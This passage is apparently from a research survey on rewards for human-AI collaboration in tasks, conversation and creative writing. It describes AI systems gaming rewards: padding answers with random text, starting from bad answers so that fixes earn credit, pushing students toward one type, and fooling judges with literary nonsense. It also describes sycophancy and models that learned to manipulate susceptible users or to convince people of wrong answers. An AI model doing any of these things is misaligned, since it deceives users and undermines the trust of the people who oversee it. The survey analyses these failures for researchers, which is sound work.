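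The pictures may explain part of these differences, since a picture that misled the AI could also have made people less sure of themselves. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned each participant to a version at random. People abandoned correct answers more often with the version that had a looser limit on harm, and recovered from mistakes more often with the version that had a stricter limit on complementarity failures. Each version had only about 17 participants, but the results suggest that controlling the AI's lists affects people's final decisions. The method can't be used for open-ended discovery, where nobody can reveal the correct answer afterwards.

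### Paying for a partner's improvement

Noorani and colleagues adjust thresholds and don't train the AI to be a better partner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, turn a similar idea into a reward for training. In their method, WaltzRL, one language model answers a user and another comments on the answer, which the first can then revise. An answer c earns a score R(c) of 1 if a judge model considers it neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and otherwise 0. The commenting model's main reward is the change that its feedback produces:

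improvement reward = R(revised answer) − R(first answer)

The improvement reward is 1 if the feedback repairs a bad answer, −1 if it spoils a good one, and 0 if the score stays the same. The commenting model also has to flag whether the first answer was unsafe or an unnecessary refusal. If it flags neither, the exchange ends without a revision and this reward is 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared several systems, all built on the same small model. The table gives the average rates over three tests of unsafe answers and two of unnecessary refusals:

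| System | Unsafe answers | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two models, feedback rewarded for the revised answer's score | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| WaltzRL, feedback rewarded for improvement | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Much of the progress came from ordinary training. Rewarding the commenting model for improving the answer, instead of for the final score, cut unsafe answers by more than half but slightly increased refusals. This makes sense because a final score also rewards that model when the first answer was already good and the feedback contributed nothing.

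When the commenting model received the improvement reward regardless of whether its flags were right, the flags became less accurate during training. This reward doesn't penalize a false alarm as long as the revised answer is still acceptable, and the model can never earn it by flagging nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore reward improvement only when the flags are correct.

Like the regret in PAIRED, improvement is a difference between two scores, so an agent can also raise it by lowering the score it starts from. Over several rounds, the improvements add up to the last score minus the first, so an agent can't gain by spoiling an answer midway and then repairing it, but it can gain by starting with a bad one. WaltzRL's overall objective adds up both models' rewards over all rounds. If the improvement reward has a weight of 1 and we ignore the bonuses for flags and format, a good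 first answer earns a total of 1. A bad first answer that the pair then repairs earns 0 for the first version, 1 for the improvement and 1 for the revision, a total of 2.

In practice, the models have little opportunity to exploit this, because each trains on its own reward and a good first answer earns more. A tutor with the same reward would have more control over the starting point. It could withhold a hint until the student had failed once, or begin with a confusing explanation.

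The reward also doesn't distinguish between teaching a partner and doing the work for them. In WaltzRL, detailed comments helped, since replacing them with standard sentences based on the correct flags led to more unsafe answers and many more refusals. But the commenting model sometimes wrote out an ideal response for the other model to use. That is harmless if all that matters is giving the user a safe answer. However, a model that copies the response shows the same improvement as one that has learned from the comments, and only a later test without the commenting model would reveal the difference.

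### How an agent could score without helping

The table compares the four measures of collaboration. Rewarding improvement is most similar to the last measure, and both require someone or something to judge which answers are right.

| Reward | What it measures | Whose purposes count | Cheapest way to score without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task reward | The pair's joint success at a set task | The designer's, through the choice of task | Do all the work alone and ignore what the partner wants |
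| Social influence | How far the agent's action changes the partner's probable actions | Nobody's, unless the partner is free to ignore the agent and learns when to do so | Act at random near a partner who copies or dodges |
| Human empowerment | How much a person's choices determine what happens next | Nobody's in particular, since all reachable states count equally and bystanders count for nothing | Open up options that the person will never use |
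| Complementarity with a limit on harm | How often the agent keeps a person's correct answers and supplies those they missed | The user's, through the rules and limits they set | List so many answers that the correct one is nearly always included |

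## Rewards for collaborating in conversation

Most conversations have no result that a program can count, as it can count soups in Overcooked. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a personal statement may not know what they want until they see a draft. Designers have therefore based rewards on people's ratings of single replies, on a judge model's score for how interactive the conversation was, and on simulations of how the conversation would continue. All of these can reward a language model for seeming helpful when it isn't.

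### Rating one reply at a time

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains to score highly with that second model. The designer usually subtracts a penalty to keep the chatbot from changing too much:

reward = predicted rating − β × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot's probabilities for its reply and those of the model it started from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the predicted rating reduces many values to one number. Adding traits that raters tend to like, such as length and politeness, can be an easier way to raise that number than improving the answer.

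Rating single replies also discourages questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One assistant immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. Another first asks what the user needs. A judge model rated the incorrect code as more helpful than the question. A score for correct code gave both replies 0, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second reply contained no code yet.

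### Simulating the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues propose, rewards a reply for what it leads to:

1. Each practice conversation has a hidden goal, such as an article that the user wants to write. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. Its instructions describe the goal and tell it to write in the style of the user's earlier messages.
2. The assistant writes a reply.
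3. The user simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for up to w more turns. They do this several times from the same point.
4. Each continuation gets a score, and the average is the reward for the reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a whole conversation has three terms:

score = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S is the task reward, which measures how well the final answer matches a reference solution. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. J is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the conversation was.

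Suppose λ is 0.0002. If the assistant writes the wrong code and the conversation takes 2,000 tokens, with an interactivity rating of 0.5, the score is 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. If it asks a question first and then writes the right code within 1,500 tokens, with a rating of 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.6. In Wu and colleagues' example, the question also earned a much higher reward than the code when the reward was calculated by looking two or three turns ahead.

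But the formula can also reward unnecessary questions. If the request was already clear, an extra question of 100 tokens adds 0.02 to the penalty, so it increases the reward whenever it raises the judge's rating by more than that. The penalty is also capped at 1. With this λ, a conversation reaches the cap at 5,000 tokens, and anything the assistant adds after that carries no further penalty.

### Results with simulated and real users

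Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to help with documents, code and mathematics. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and two trained versions. One version used PPO, which raises the reward directly, and the other used online DPO, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two replies. Interactivity is a judge model's rating, rescaled to 0–100.

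| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained with PPO | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the original article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 78 | 92 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 41 | 52 |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |
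| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 52 | 60 |

Both trained versions did better on every task, but their interactivity ratings rose much more than the quality of their work. On documents and code, the version with the higher interactivity rating produced worse results than the other. Training had rewarded a judge's rating of interactivity, so a large rise in that rating is weak evidence of better collaboration. The task scores are better evidence, although they rose by a few percentage points from a low baseline.

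Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of three assistants (untrained, told to ask questions, or trained) for at least eight turns, without knowing which it was. People using the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the untrained one and spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of them rated their document "very good", compared with 39% for the untrained assistant. The ratings may partly reflect how much people enjoyed the conversation, though that would not explain the time saved as easily.

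### Needless questions

Some evidence suggests that CollabLLM asks for clarification too often. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on code with questions about short texts. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. On a set of 100 ambiguous and 900 clear questions, it would make about 37 more useful requests for clarification and 163 more needless ones than before training.

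The model had not trained on these questions, so it may have carried over a habit that helps with vague coding requests rather than gamed the reward. In the writing study, one participant complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given. But participants spent 15.6% less time with the trained assistant than with the one that was only told to ask questions.

A simulated user can make questions look more useful than they are. In the document task, the simulator works from a summary of the finished article, so it always has something definite to tell the assistant. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-PINGEVAL* that real people may start with only a vague sense of their goals and can be lazy or imprecise. They add that better simulators could raise or lower an assistant's results. A more realistic simulator would misunderstand more often, while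 a more capable one might explain itself better than people do.

### A reward for learning who the user is

An assistant can also learn about the user during a conversation. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to teach simulated students, some of whom preferred hands-on activities and others stories or lectures. The model did not know a student's preference in advance. After each turn, a separate language model with fixed weights read the conversation and estimated the probability that the student was of each type. The teaching model earned one reward based on this estimate and another for the quality of the conversation.

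Wan and colleagues compared several versions of this reward, including one based on information gain. Suppose the first estimate is 50% for each type. After one turn, the probability of one type rises to 90% and stays there until the tenth. The table shows what the teacher would earn over the ten turns from three of the rewards, without discounting:

| Reward | Formula for each turn | Total if the estimate is right | Total if it is wrong |
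|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | new p(true type) − old p(true type) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Accuracy | p(true type) − 0.5 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Certainty | 1 − entropy of the estimate, in bits | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The accuracy reward credits the teacher again at every turn for information it already has. Wan and colleagues found that teachers trained with this reward learned to prolong their conversations, which made the conversations worse. Teachers rewarded for improvements in the logarithm of p did not learn to prolong them, because further turns brought no more reward.

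The certainty reward does not depend on whether the estimate is right, so the teacher can earn it by making every student look like the same type. Wan and colleagues observed this and call it "controlling behavior". The teacher with this reward did best of all with students who liked hands-on activities and worst of all with the others. In one conversation, a student asked for stories and the teacher insisted on a hands-on lesson. Wan and colleagues partly attribute this behavior to the reward for conversation quality, which did not account for what the individual student wanted, because a teacher trained on that reward alone behaved similarly.

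Rewards that depend on the true type avoid this problem, but someone has to know that type. Researchers assign it to simulated students. A company training on real conversations would have to ask its users or guess, and if it guessed, the reward would again favour certainty over accuracy.

A judge model rated the lesson from the teacher rewarded for improvement as more personal in 75% of comparisons with a teacher that had no such reward, but as better overall in only 40%. For the version of the reward based on logarithms, the figures were 74% and 57.5%. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards for improvement never change which policy is best, but the theorem assumes a conversation that never ends, with later rewards discounted. In a conversation that does end, the rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, as in WaltzRL, so the teacher is rewarded for identifying the student's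 type even when that doesn't help the lesson.

Asking "how do you learn best?" was often enough to tell which of two types a user was. Real users differ in many more ways. Wan and colleagues also built a harder task, in which a fitness adviser talks to people with 20 attributes, only five of which matter for the advice. A scripted adviser succeeded 88% of the time, so the task can be solved, but this doesn't show that the reward would teach a model to solve it.

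### Rewarding messages and empathy

*CollabBench* (2026) rewards communication directly. It trains a language model to play two cooperative games, Overcooked and a game about finding household objects, with simulated partners who have different personalities. One partner might be anxious and send many messages, while another hardly communicates. The model earns a reward for finishing the task efficiently, and at every step it also earns

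step reward = F + M + J

F is 1 if the output has the right format and contains a valid action. M is 1 if the action sends a message. J is a judge model's rating from 0 to 1 of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the step was, given the partner's personality.

The paper argues that M and J keep each other in check, which discourages frequent but uninformative messages. Adding them doesn't fully achieve this, because an empty message rated 0.1 earns 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, while the most helpful possible action without a message earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If M were multiplied by J, an empty message would earn almost nothing for communication. With the sum, the main protection against empty messages is the efficiency reward, because a step spent on a message is not spent on the task.

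The model could also earn a high J for sympathy that its partner never sees. At every step, it writes its reasoning and a message, then chooses an action. If the model doesn't send the message, the partner doesn't see it, but the judge still rates it along with the reasoning and the action.

Training improved a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on both efficiency and the judge's ratings. In the household game, the average number of steps fell from about 85 to 72 when the model played the first of two roles, and from 90 to 64 when it played the second. In the first role, its empathy score rose from 2.50 to 3.33, above the 3.07 of the much larger GPT-5.2, but its helpfulness score rose only from 1.22 to 1.43, about half of GPT-5.2's 2.66. This would make sense if the model had mostly learned to sound kind, although it didn't overtake GPT-5.2 on empathy in the second role.

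Without the step reward, the model finished the household task faster than before training but gradually stopped communicating and acted as if it were alone.

Fifteen people then played with the original model, the fully trained one and the one trained without the step reward. Both trained models needed significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the fully trained model much higher for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, and described the other trained model as efficient but cold. A more pleasant partner is a benefit, but it did not clearly help these players finish sooner. The paper acknowledges that language models can fall into formulaic messages with little information, and that designing an affective reward that resists gaming is still an open problem.

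### When users' approval is the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, within days of releasing it because it was excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

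The model had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. A trial that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to finding this fault, because people like flattery. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

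In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive the users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

A simple example shows why training favours manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises their ratings from 0.5 to 1 but lowers everyone else's from 0.5 to 0. Manipulating everyone would reduce the average rating to 0.02, while manipulating only the susceptible users would raise it to 0.51. A designer who checked 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. A model that has learned to work out what kind of person it is talking to, as Wan and colleagues' teacher did,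 would be better able to target susceptible users.

Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with wordiness because both exaggerate a surface trait that raters like. They put manipulation of the judge in a separate, more advanced category. The models that singled out susceptible users had moved from exaggerating such traits to manipulating the judge.

Also in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied answers that people can check but may not check well. They used RLHF to train models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The models didn't need flattery to do this, because their answers only had to look right to someone with little time to check. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions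 and 18.3% for the programs.

### Apologies, agreement and giving up early

The models in those experiments were much weaker than today's, and their partners were people or simulations of people. Eisenstein and colleagues tested more recent models in games where two language models have to combine what they know. A program can check the result, so nobody has to rate the conversation or simulate a user. In one game, each player sees a chess position that the other can't see. Both positions come from the same chess game, and the players have to work out which came first. A sycophantic player might give in to its partner and ignore the evidence on its own board.

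Eisenstein and colleagues looked for conversations in which one player suggested an answer without committing to it. This happened in 21% of conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Partners accepted correct suggestions far more often than incorrect ones. Accepted suggestions were right 95% of the time for Pro and 90% for Flash, higher than the models' overall accuracy of 91% and 83%. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that accepting early suggestions did not significantly harm the results.

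Pro still accepted incorrect suggestions about as often as chance would predict, and Flash did so more often. The damage was small partly because most of the suggestions were correct. A model that accepts incorrect suggestions this often could lose much more with a less reliable partner.

The models were also sycophantic in style. Pro apologised in about 20% of its chess conversations. In one conversation between two Flash players, one apologised for a mistake it hadn't made and then repeated the same claim. A judge model found uncritical agreement or acceptance of an unsupported claim in 16% to 20% of conversations, but these rates were not clearly linked to how well the models played.

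Other failures mattered more. Eisenstein and colleagues gave each player a total of 128 tokens and varied how many turns the player had to spread them over. More turns should never hurt, because the players could spread what they would have said in two turns over the extra ones. Yet the extra turns usually didn't help, and they made results worse when the players had to identify a picture from a description. In one such game, Pro used on average fewer than four of the 16 available turns, because it answered before it had checked enough. In another game, the players had to find the one person who appeared in both of their databases. With 16 turns, a program that suggested people at random did better than every model except Pro with extended reasoning.

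People playing a similar picture game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models, and used only about 60 words per conversation in total. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, chose from more pictures and could not answer that there was no match. But it suggests that rewarding longer or less agreeable conversation would not address the main problem, which is deciding what to say, what to ask and when to stop.

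A penalty for agreement would also discourage a model from accepting good advice. Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that standard preference training doesn't teach a model to tell helpful suggestions from misleading ones, unless the reward already captures how those suggestions affect the outcome. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, separate a model's tendency to follow its partner from its general confidence. They consider two players who take turns to state the probability that an answer is right:

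stated probability = 0.5 + c × (own estimate − 0.5) + λ × (partner's last statement − 0.5)

A player's own estimate already gives its partner's statement as much weight as the evidence justifies, so a positive λ means that the player moves further towards its partner than it should. The number c is above 1 for an overconfident player and below 1 for an underconfident one. If a player's own estimate is 0.4, its partner has just said 0.9, c is 1 and λ is 0.5, the player says 0.6 and so seems to support an answer it considers unlikely.

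This kind of sycophancy can be corrected without retraining the player. Anyone who knows c, λ and the partner's statement can work backwards from 0.6 to 0.4, and Shi and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, a program could learn the correction from past cases. In a maze that two language models had to solve together, the probabilities they stated were often no more useful than naming a move, but correcting them consistently improved the results. The correction requires past cases in which someone knows the right answer, and there is no such record when a chatbot praises a bad poem.

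## Rewards for joint creative work

When a person and a language model write a poem together, there is no right answer to check it against, and it isn't clear what should count as writing together. A designer could base the reward on the poem's quality, its originality, how much each side contributed, how satisfied the person feels, or what the person can write afterwards without help. Current training for creativity concentrates on quality and originality.

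### One story, five verdicts

Suppose Maya, an amateur writer, has an idea for a story about a lighthouse keeper who forges his logbook. She works on it with a chatbot, which writes 700 of the finished story's 1,000 words.

| Measure | How a designer could calculate it | Result for Maya's story |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Readers' average rating out of 10 | 8, compared with 6 for her last story |
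| Novelty | Distance from other people's stories on the same theme | Low, because the chatbot suggested the same ending to many other users |
| Share | Words from each side | 30% Maya, 70% chatbot |
| Satisfaction | Maya's own rating out of 7 | 6 |
| Later ability | Readers' rating of her next story, written alone | 6, no better than before |

The collaboration succeeded if judged by quality or satisfaction, but Maya learned nothing measurable and the story resembles many others. How much Maya contributed depends on what the designer counts, since she wrote less than a third of the words but came up with the keeper and the forged logbook.

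Each measure would also reward something other than collaboration. The chatbot could raise quality by writing the whole story, novelty by choosing strange words, and satisfaction by praising Maya. A reward for equal shares would encourage it to pad the story or hold back until the word counts matched. Maya's later ability is harder to fake, but the result might not arrive for months, and by then it would be difficult to tell which conversation had helped.

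### Measuring who wrote what

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) measures contribution by estimating what fraction of the final text came from AI suggestions that the writer accepted. Another approach, which *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) traces to research on machine translation, counts the edits between the machine's draft and the final text. This credits the person for revising, but it also gives them more credit when the draft is worse. If Maya has to change 100 words of a good 1,000-word draft, her share is about 10%, but if the draft is poor and she changes 600, it is about 60%. A chatbot rewarded for her share could therefore get a higher reward by writing a worse draft.

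A designer could ask people how much they feel a text is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* averages four ratings from 1 to 7, for ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that people feel less ownership the less they write. Suggesting whole paragraphs may improve the writing but makes people feel less ownership of it, so quality and ownership can conflict in practice as well as in Maya's case.

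Writers may claim authorship of AI-assisted text that they don't feel they own, as *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* notes. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes a finding that people claimed authorship more readily when their help came from an AI than when it came from a person. *Authorship Drift* (2026) examines people's perceptions together with their actual use of AI text, which it says few studies have done. Even fewer seem to have examined what writers can do without help after working with an AI. If a chatbot were rewarded only for Maya's feeling of ownership, it could game the reward by repeatedly telling her that all the best ideas were hers.

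### How training rewards creativity

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO, which CollabLLM also used to teach a model to prefer the better of two replies. Their pairs come from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. In each pair, the preferred response is the one that human raters scored as more creative. The new method makes some pairs count for more than others:

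loss for a pair = (λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality) × ordinary loss

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and the designer chooses the four λ weights. The scores describe only the preferred response:

1. Diversity is its average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the same prompt. A program turns each response into a list of numbers and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity.
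2. Novelty compares the words within the response. The program calculates how far apart they are in meaning on average, does the same for the other responses, and takes the absolute difference.
3. Surprise is 2^(−log₂ P), where P is the probability that another language model gives to the response. Ismayilzada and colleagues call this perplexity, which usually averages over the words so that a long text doesn't score higher merely for its length.
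4. Quality is the score from a separate model that has learned to predict human preferences.

The program rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1 before adding them. If all four weights are 1, a metaphor with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 has a total of 2.7. It has three times as much influence on training as a metaphor with a total of 0.9.

This design limits gaming because human raters decide which response wins, and the scores affect only how strongly the model learns from each choice. A string of random words would score very high for surprise, but it could affect training only if raters had preferred it to another response. The model can't add such strings during training, because the responses are fixed in advance.

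### What readers preferred

By automatic measures, the trained models' output was much more novel, diverse and surprising than that of ordinary chatbots such as GPT-4o, with little loss of quality. Each version usually did best on the measure used to weight its training. These results are weak evidence, like CollabLLM's interactivity ratings, because the tests used the same formulas as the training.

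Ismayilzada and colleagues also asked people to choose the more creative of two responses without knowing that AI had written them. The version that used diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality score made the results slightly worse.

The test was small, using only four prompts from one sentence-completion task. Its 320 comparisons covered five new models and four existing ones, or about 16 per pairing. If a model won 12 of 16, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 48% to 93%. The results suggest that people found the completions more creative, but provide little evidence about stories or poems. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt didn't ask for them.

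### When the model writes what it is scored on

Newer methods score responses that the model writes during training, so the model can learn to write whatever raises the score. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned one reward for correct answers to school mathematics problems and another for varied responses. It learned to give the correct answer first, which secured the correctness reward, and then add random or irrelevant text, which increased the variety reward.

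The researchers tried multiplying the diversity reward by a measure of how closely the response matched the prompt in meaning. The model then added random text that was superficially related to the prompt. This did not happen when a learned model scored the quality of the whole response, because the padding lowered the score.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds several such protections into a method called MoDA. The same language model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and each answer earns

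reward = λ_q × quality + λ_d × gate × distance − penalties

The distance is the difference in meaning between an answer and the closest of the other five. If five answers are identical and a sixth is completely different, the five earn nothing for diversity. Averaging the distances, as in *Creative Preference Optimization*, would give them some credit for differing from the sixth. The gate is 1 if a learned model's quality score for the answer reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a bizarre but poor answer earns no diversity reward. The penalties are for excessive length, switching to another language and formatting tricks.

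The threshold depends on five answers from the model before training:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the original model's answers score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer can earn the full diversity reward even if it scores below the original average of 4, although the separate quality term still rewards better answers more.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different answers, compared with about 18 before training. Its scores on tests of general ability also rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. These are real gains, but varied answers aren't necessarily meaningful to a reader, and for stories, how well the quality gate works depends on the model that scores quality.

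### Do the scores match readers' judgments?

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared several common measures with people's ratings of 200 short stories. Humans wrote half of the stories, and five language models wrote the rest. Perplexity, the basis of the surprise score above, had a weak negative correlation with almost everything readers rated, including how effective a story was (−0.23). Readers also tended to give lower creativity ratings to stories whose sentences were further apart in meaning. The Creativity Index, which was designed specifically to measure creativity, had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings.

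Training with such measures may still work despite these results. *Creative Preference Optimization* used them only to weight choices that people had already made, and its surprise score may work better for single sentences than for stories. Readers also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any measure can match their ratings. But the results are evidence against rewarding perplexity directly, because a model could raise it by writing less coherently.

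The judge model did little better. Readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge, which didn't know who had written which, gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story 5. For a designer, this lack of variation is as serious as the judge's bias toward AI stories, because a model learns nothing from stories that all earn the same reward.

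Even on human stories, the judge's ratings for surprise barely correlated with readers' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.01). Its creativity ratings were most closely linked to its ratings for elaborateness, whereas readers' were more closely linked to qualities such as novelty, surprise and value. Training a model on this judge's scores would reward it for adding detail.

### Nonsense that sounds literary

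Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether style alone could raise a judge model's ratings. He published his first results in August 2025 and later extended the tests to OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes his method. He began with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

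The models consistently preferred the nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. One of the most extreme passages, which they rated highly, began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's rating of it.

After his first tests, Heilig noticed that GPT had started to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. If so, this did not fix the general weakness, which he still found in later models. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge who wasn't involved, doubted that people are very different, but warned that the effect could be exploited where humans rarely check an AI's work.

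Heilig's research had not been peer-reviewed when The Star reported it in March 2026, and there seems to be no exact replication. The closest independent result comes from *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which asked small language models to choose the more creative of two texts, a story and a scrambled copy of it. Before the models were trained to follow instructions, they chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. After the first stage of that training, one of them chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. The word "creative" seems to have caused the problem, because the models recovered when asked which story was better.

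The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested has the opposite tendency in one respect, since it rated stories with less predictable words lower for originality and novelty. Different models, prompts and text lengths could explain the difference. A designer therefore can't correct judge models in general by subtracting a fixed bonus for strangeness, because some of them already undervalue it.

None of these experiments trained a writing model on the judge's ratings. Heilig supplied the nonsense himself, so his tests show that a high-scoring loophole exists, but not that a model would learn to exploit it in training. Training on such ratings would reward a model for doing so, and Heilig warns that the effect could be passed on as companies use AI models to judge other models' work.

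### Better stories that resemble one another

A judge that rates one story at a time could miss a loss of variety across stories, even if it had perfect taste. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment in which some people wrote short stories alone and others could get ideas from a language model. They excluded evaluations of stories whose writers were supposed to work alone but admitted using AI. The remaining data included 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories, or about 12 per story, from 600 evaluators.

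Doshi and Hauser report that readers found stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The benefit was greatest for less creative writers. But the stories with AI ideas were more similar to one another than the stories people had written alone.

AI can improve the ratings of individual stories while reducing the variety among them, because a reader who sees one story doesn't know how many others share its ending. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that the problem could grow because writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more, which reduces the variety further. In the experiment, the model offered ideas and the writers did what was best for their own stories, without anyone gaming anything.

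A diversity reward such as MoDA's addresses only part of this. It compares six answers to the same prompt, so it would detect the model giving Maya the same ending six times, but not giving that ending to both Maya and another user writing about a shipwreck. To prevent the second kind of repetition, a designer would have to compare stories across users.

### Can expert readers supply the reward?

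One response to these failures is that nobody can specify taste, so a model trained on any score will eventually exploit it. Another is that experts can judge which of two stories is better without specifying taste, as long as new comparisons replace the old ones when the model's writing changes.

Experts disagree a great deal about individual qualities of a story. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues in which three experts applied pass-or-fail tests of creativity to each of 48 stories. For qualities such as pacing and character, agreement (κ) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts pass half of the stories, two of them agree about 64% to 70% of the time. However, *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reports that agreement was strong when the study combined all 14 tests. Individual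 disagreements can average out, so a panel may provide a usable reward even when one expert's opinion of the pacing does not.

Experts also notice things that other readers don't. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with writing by a language model given a prompt and examples, while lay readers had no clear preference. Lay readers often praised writing for being clear or easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and inner life, and often gave similar reasons for their choices. After researchers trained language models further on high-quality books, experts preferred the AI's writing in 62.2% of comparisons, so further training could change what they were responding to. But the models were trained on the books, not on the experts' votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained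 to maximise those votes.

Choosing ordinary readers instead would produce a different reward. Politis' *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής* describes an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in which 1,682 Americans each read one of six short stories. They rated the three by GPT-4 higher than the three by published human authors. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* suggests this may be because AI stories are usually clearer and less complex. Three pairs of stories are too few to support a general claim about human and AI fiction.

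The readers also rated stories higher when the researchers had labelled them as human, whether or not the label was true. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites a similar effect with metaphors, which people found more meaningful when they thought a famous poet had written them. A designer who collects ratings of joint work therefore has to decide what to tell readers about who wrote it, because this will affect the reward.

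Training usually needs far more comparisons than experts can make, so a learned model has to predict their choices, as in RLHF. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) used such a predictor to train a storytelling model, and reports that the model wrote better stories than strong existing models did. The predictor matched human judgments of creativity 68% of the time, while guessing between two stories would match 50% of the time. The predictor is useful, but it is wrong often enough that a model trained with it has many errors to exploit.

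The comparisons would need renewing because, as *POLARIS* (2026) explains, the predictor becomes less reliable as the model trains and its stories become less like those the predictor learned from. *POLARIS* avoids this by using a judge model with a detailed list of criteria, but that brings back the risk that Heilig found. Fresh comparisons could correct a predictor that had started giving nonsense high scores, because experts would reject the nonsense, but they could not correct a weakness that the experts shared.

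The case against scores is strongest for perplexity and for judge models without human checks. The case for experts shows that a panel's preferences contain real information about writing. Neither shows whether those preferences would remain a reliable guide to quality after a model had been trained on them repeatedly. To test this, researchers could train a model over several rounds to maximise the predicted choices of one panel, then ask a second panel that had played no part in the training whether the stories had improved.

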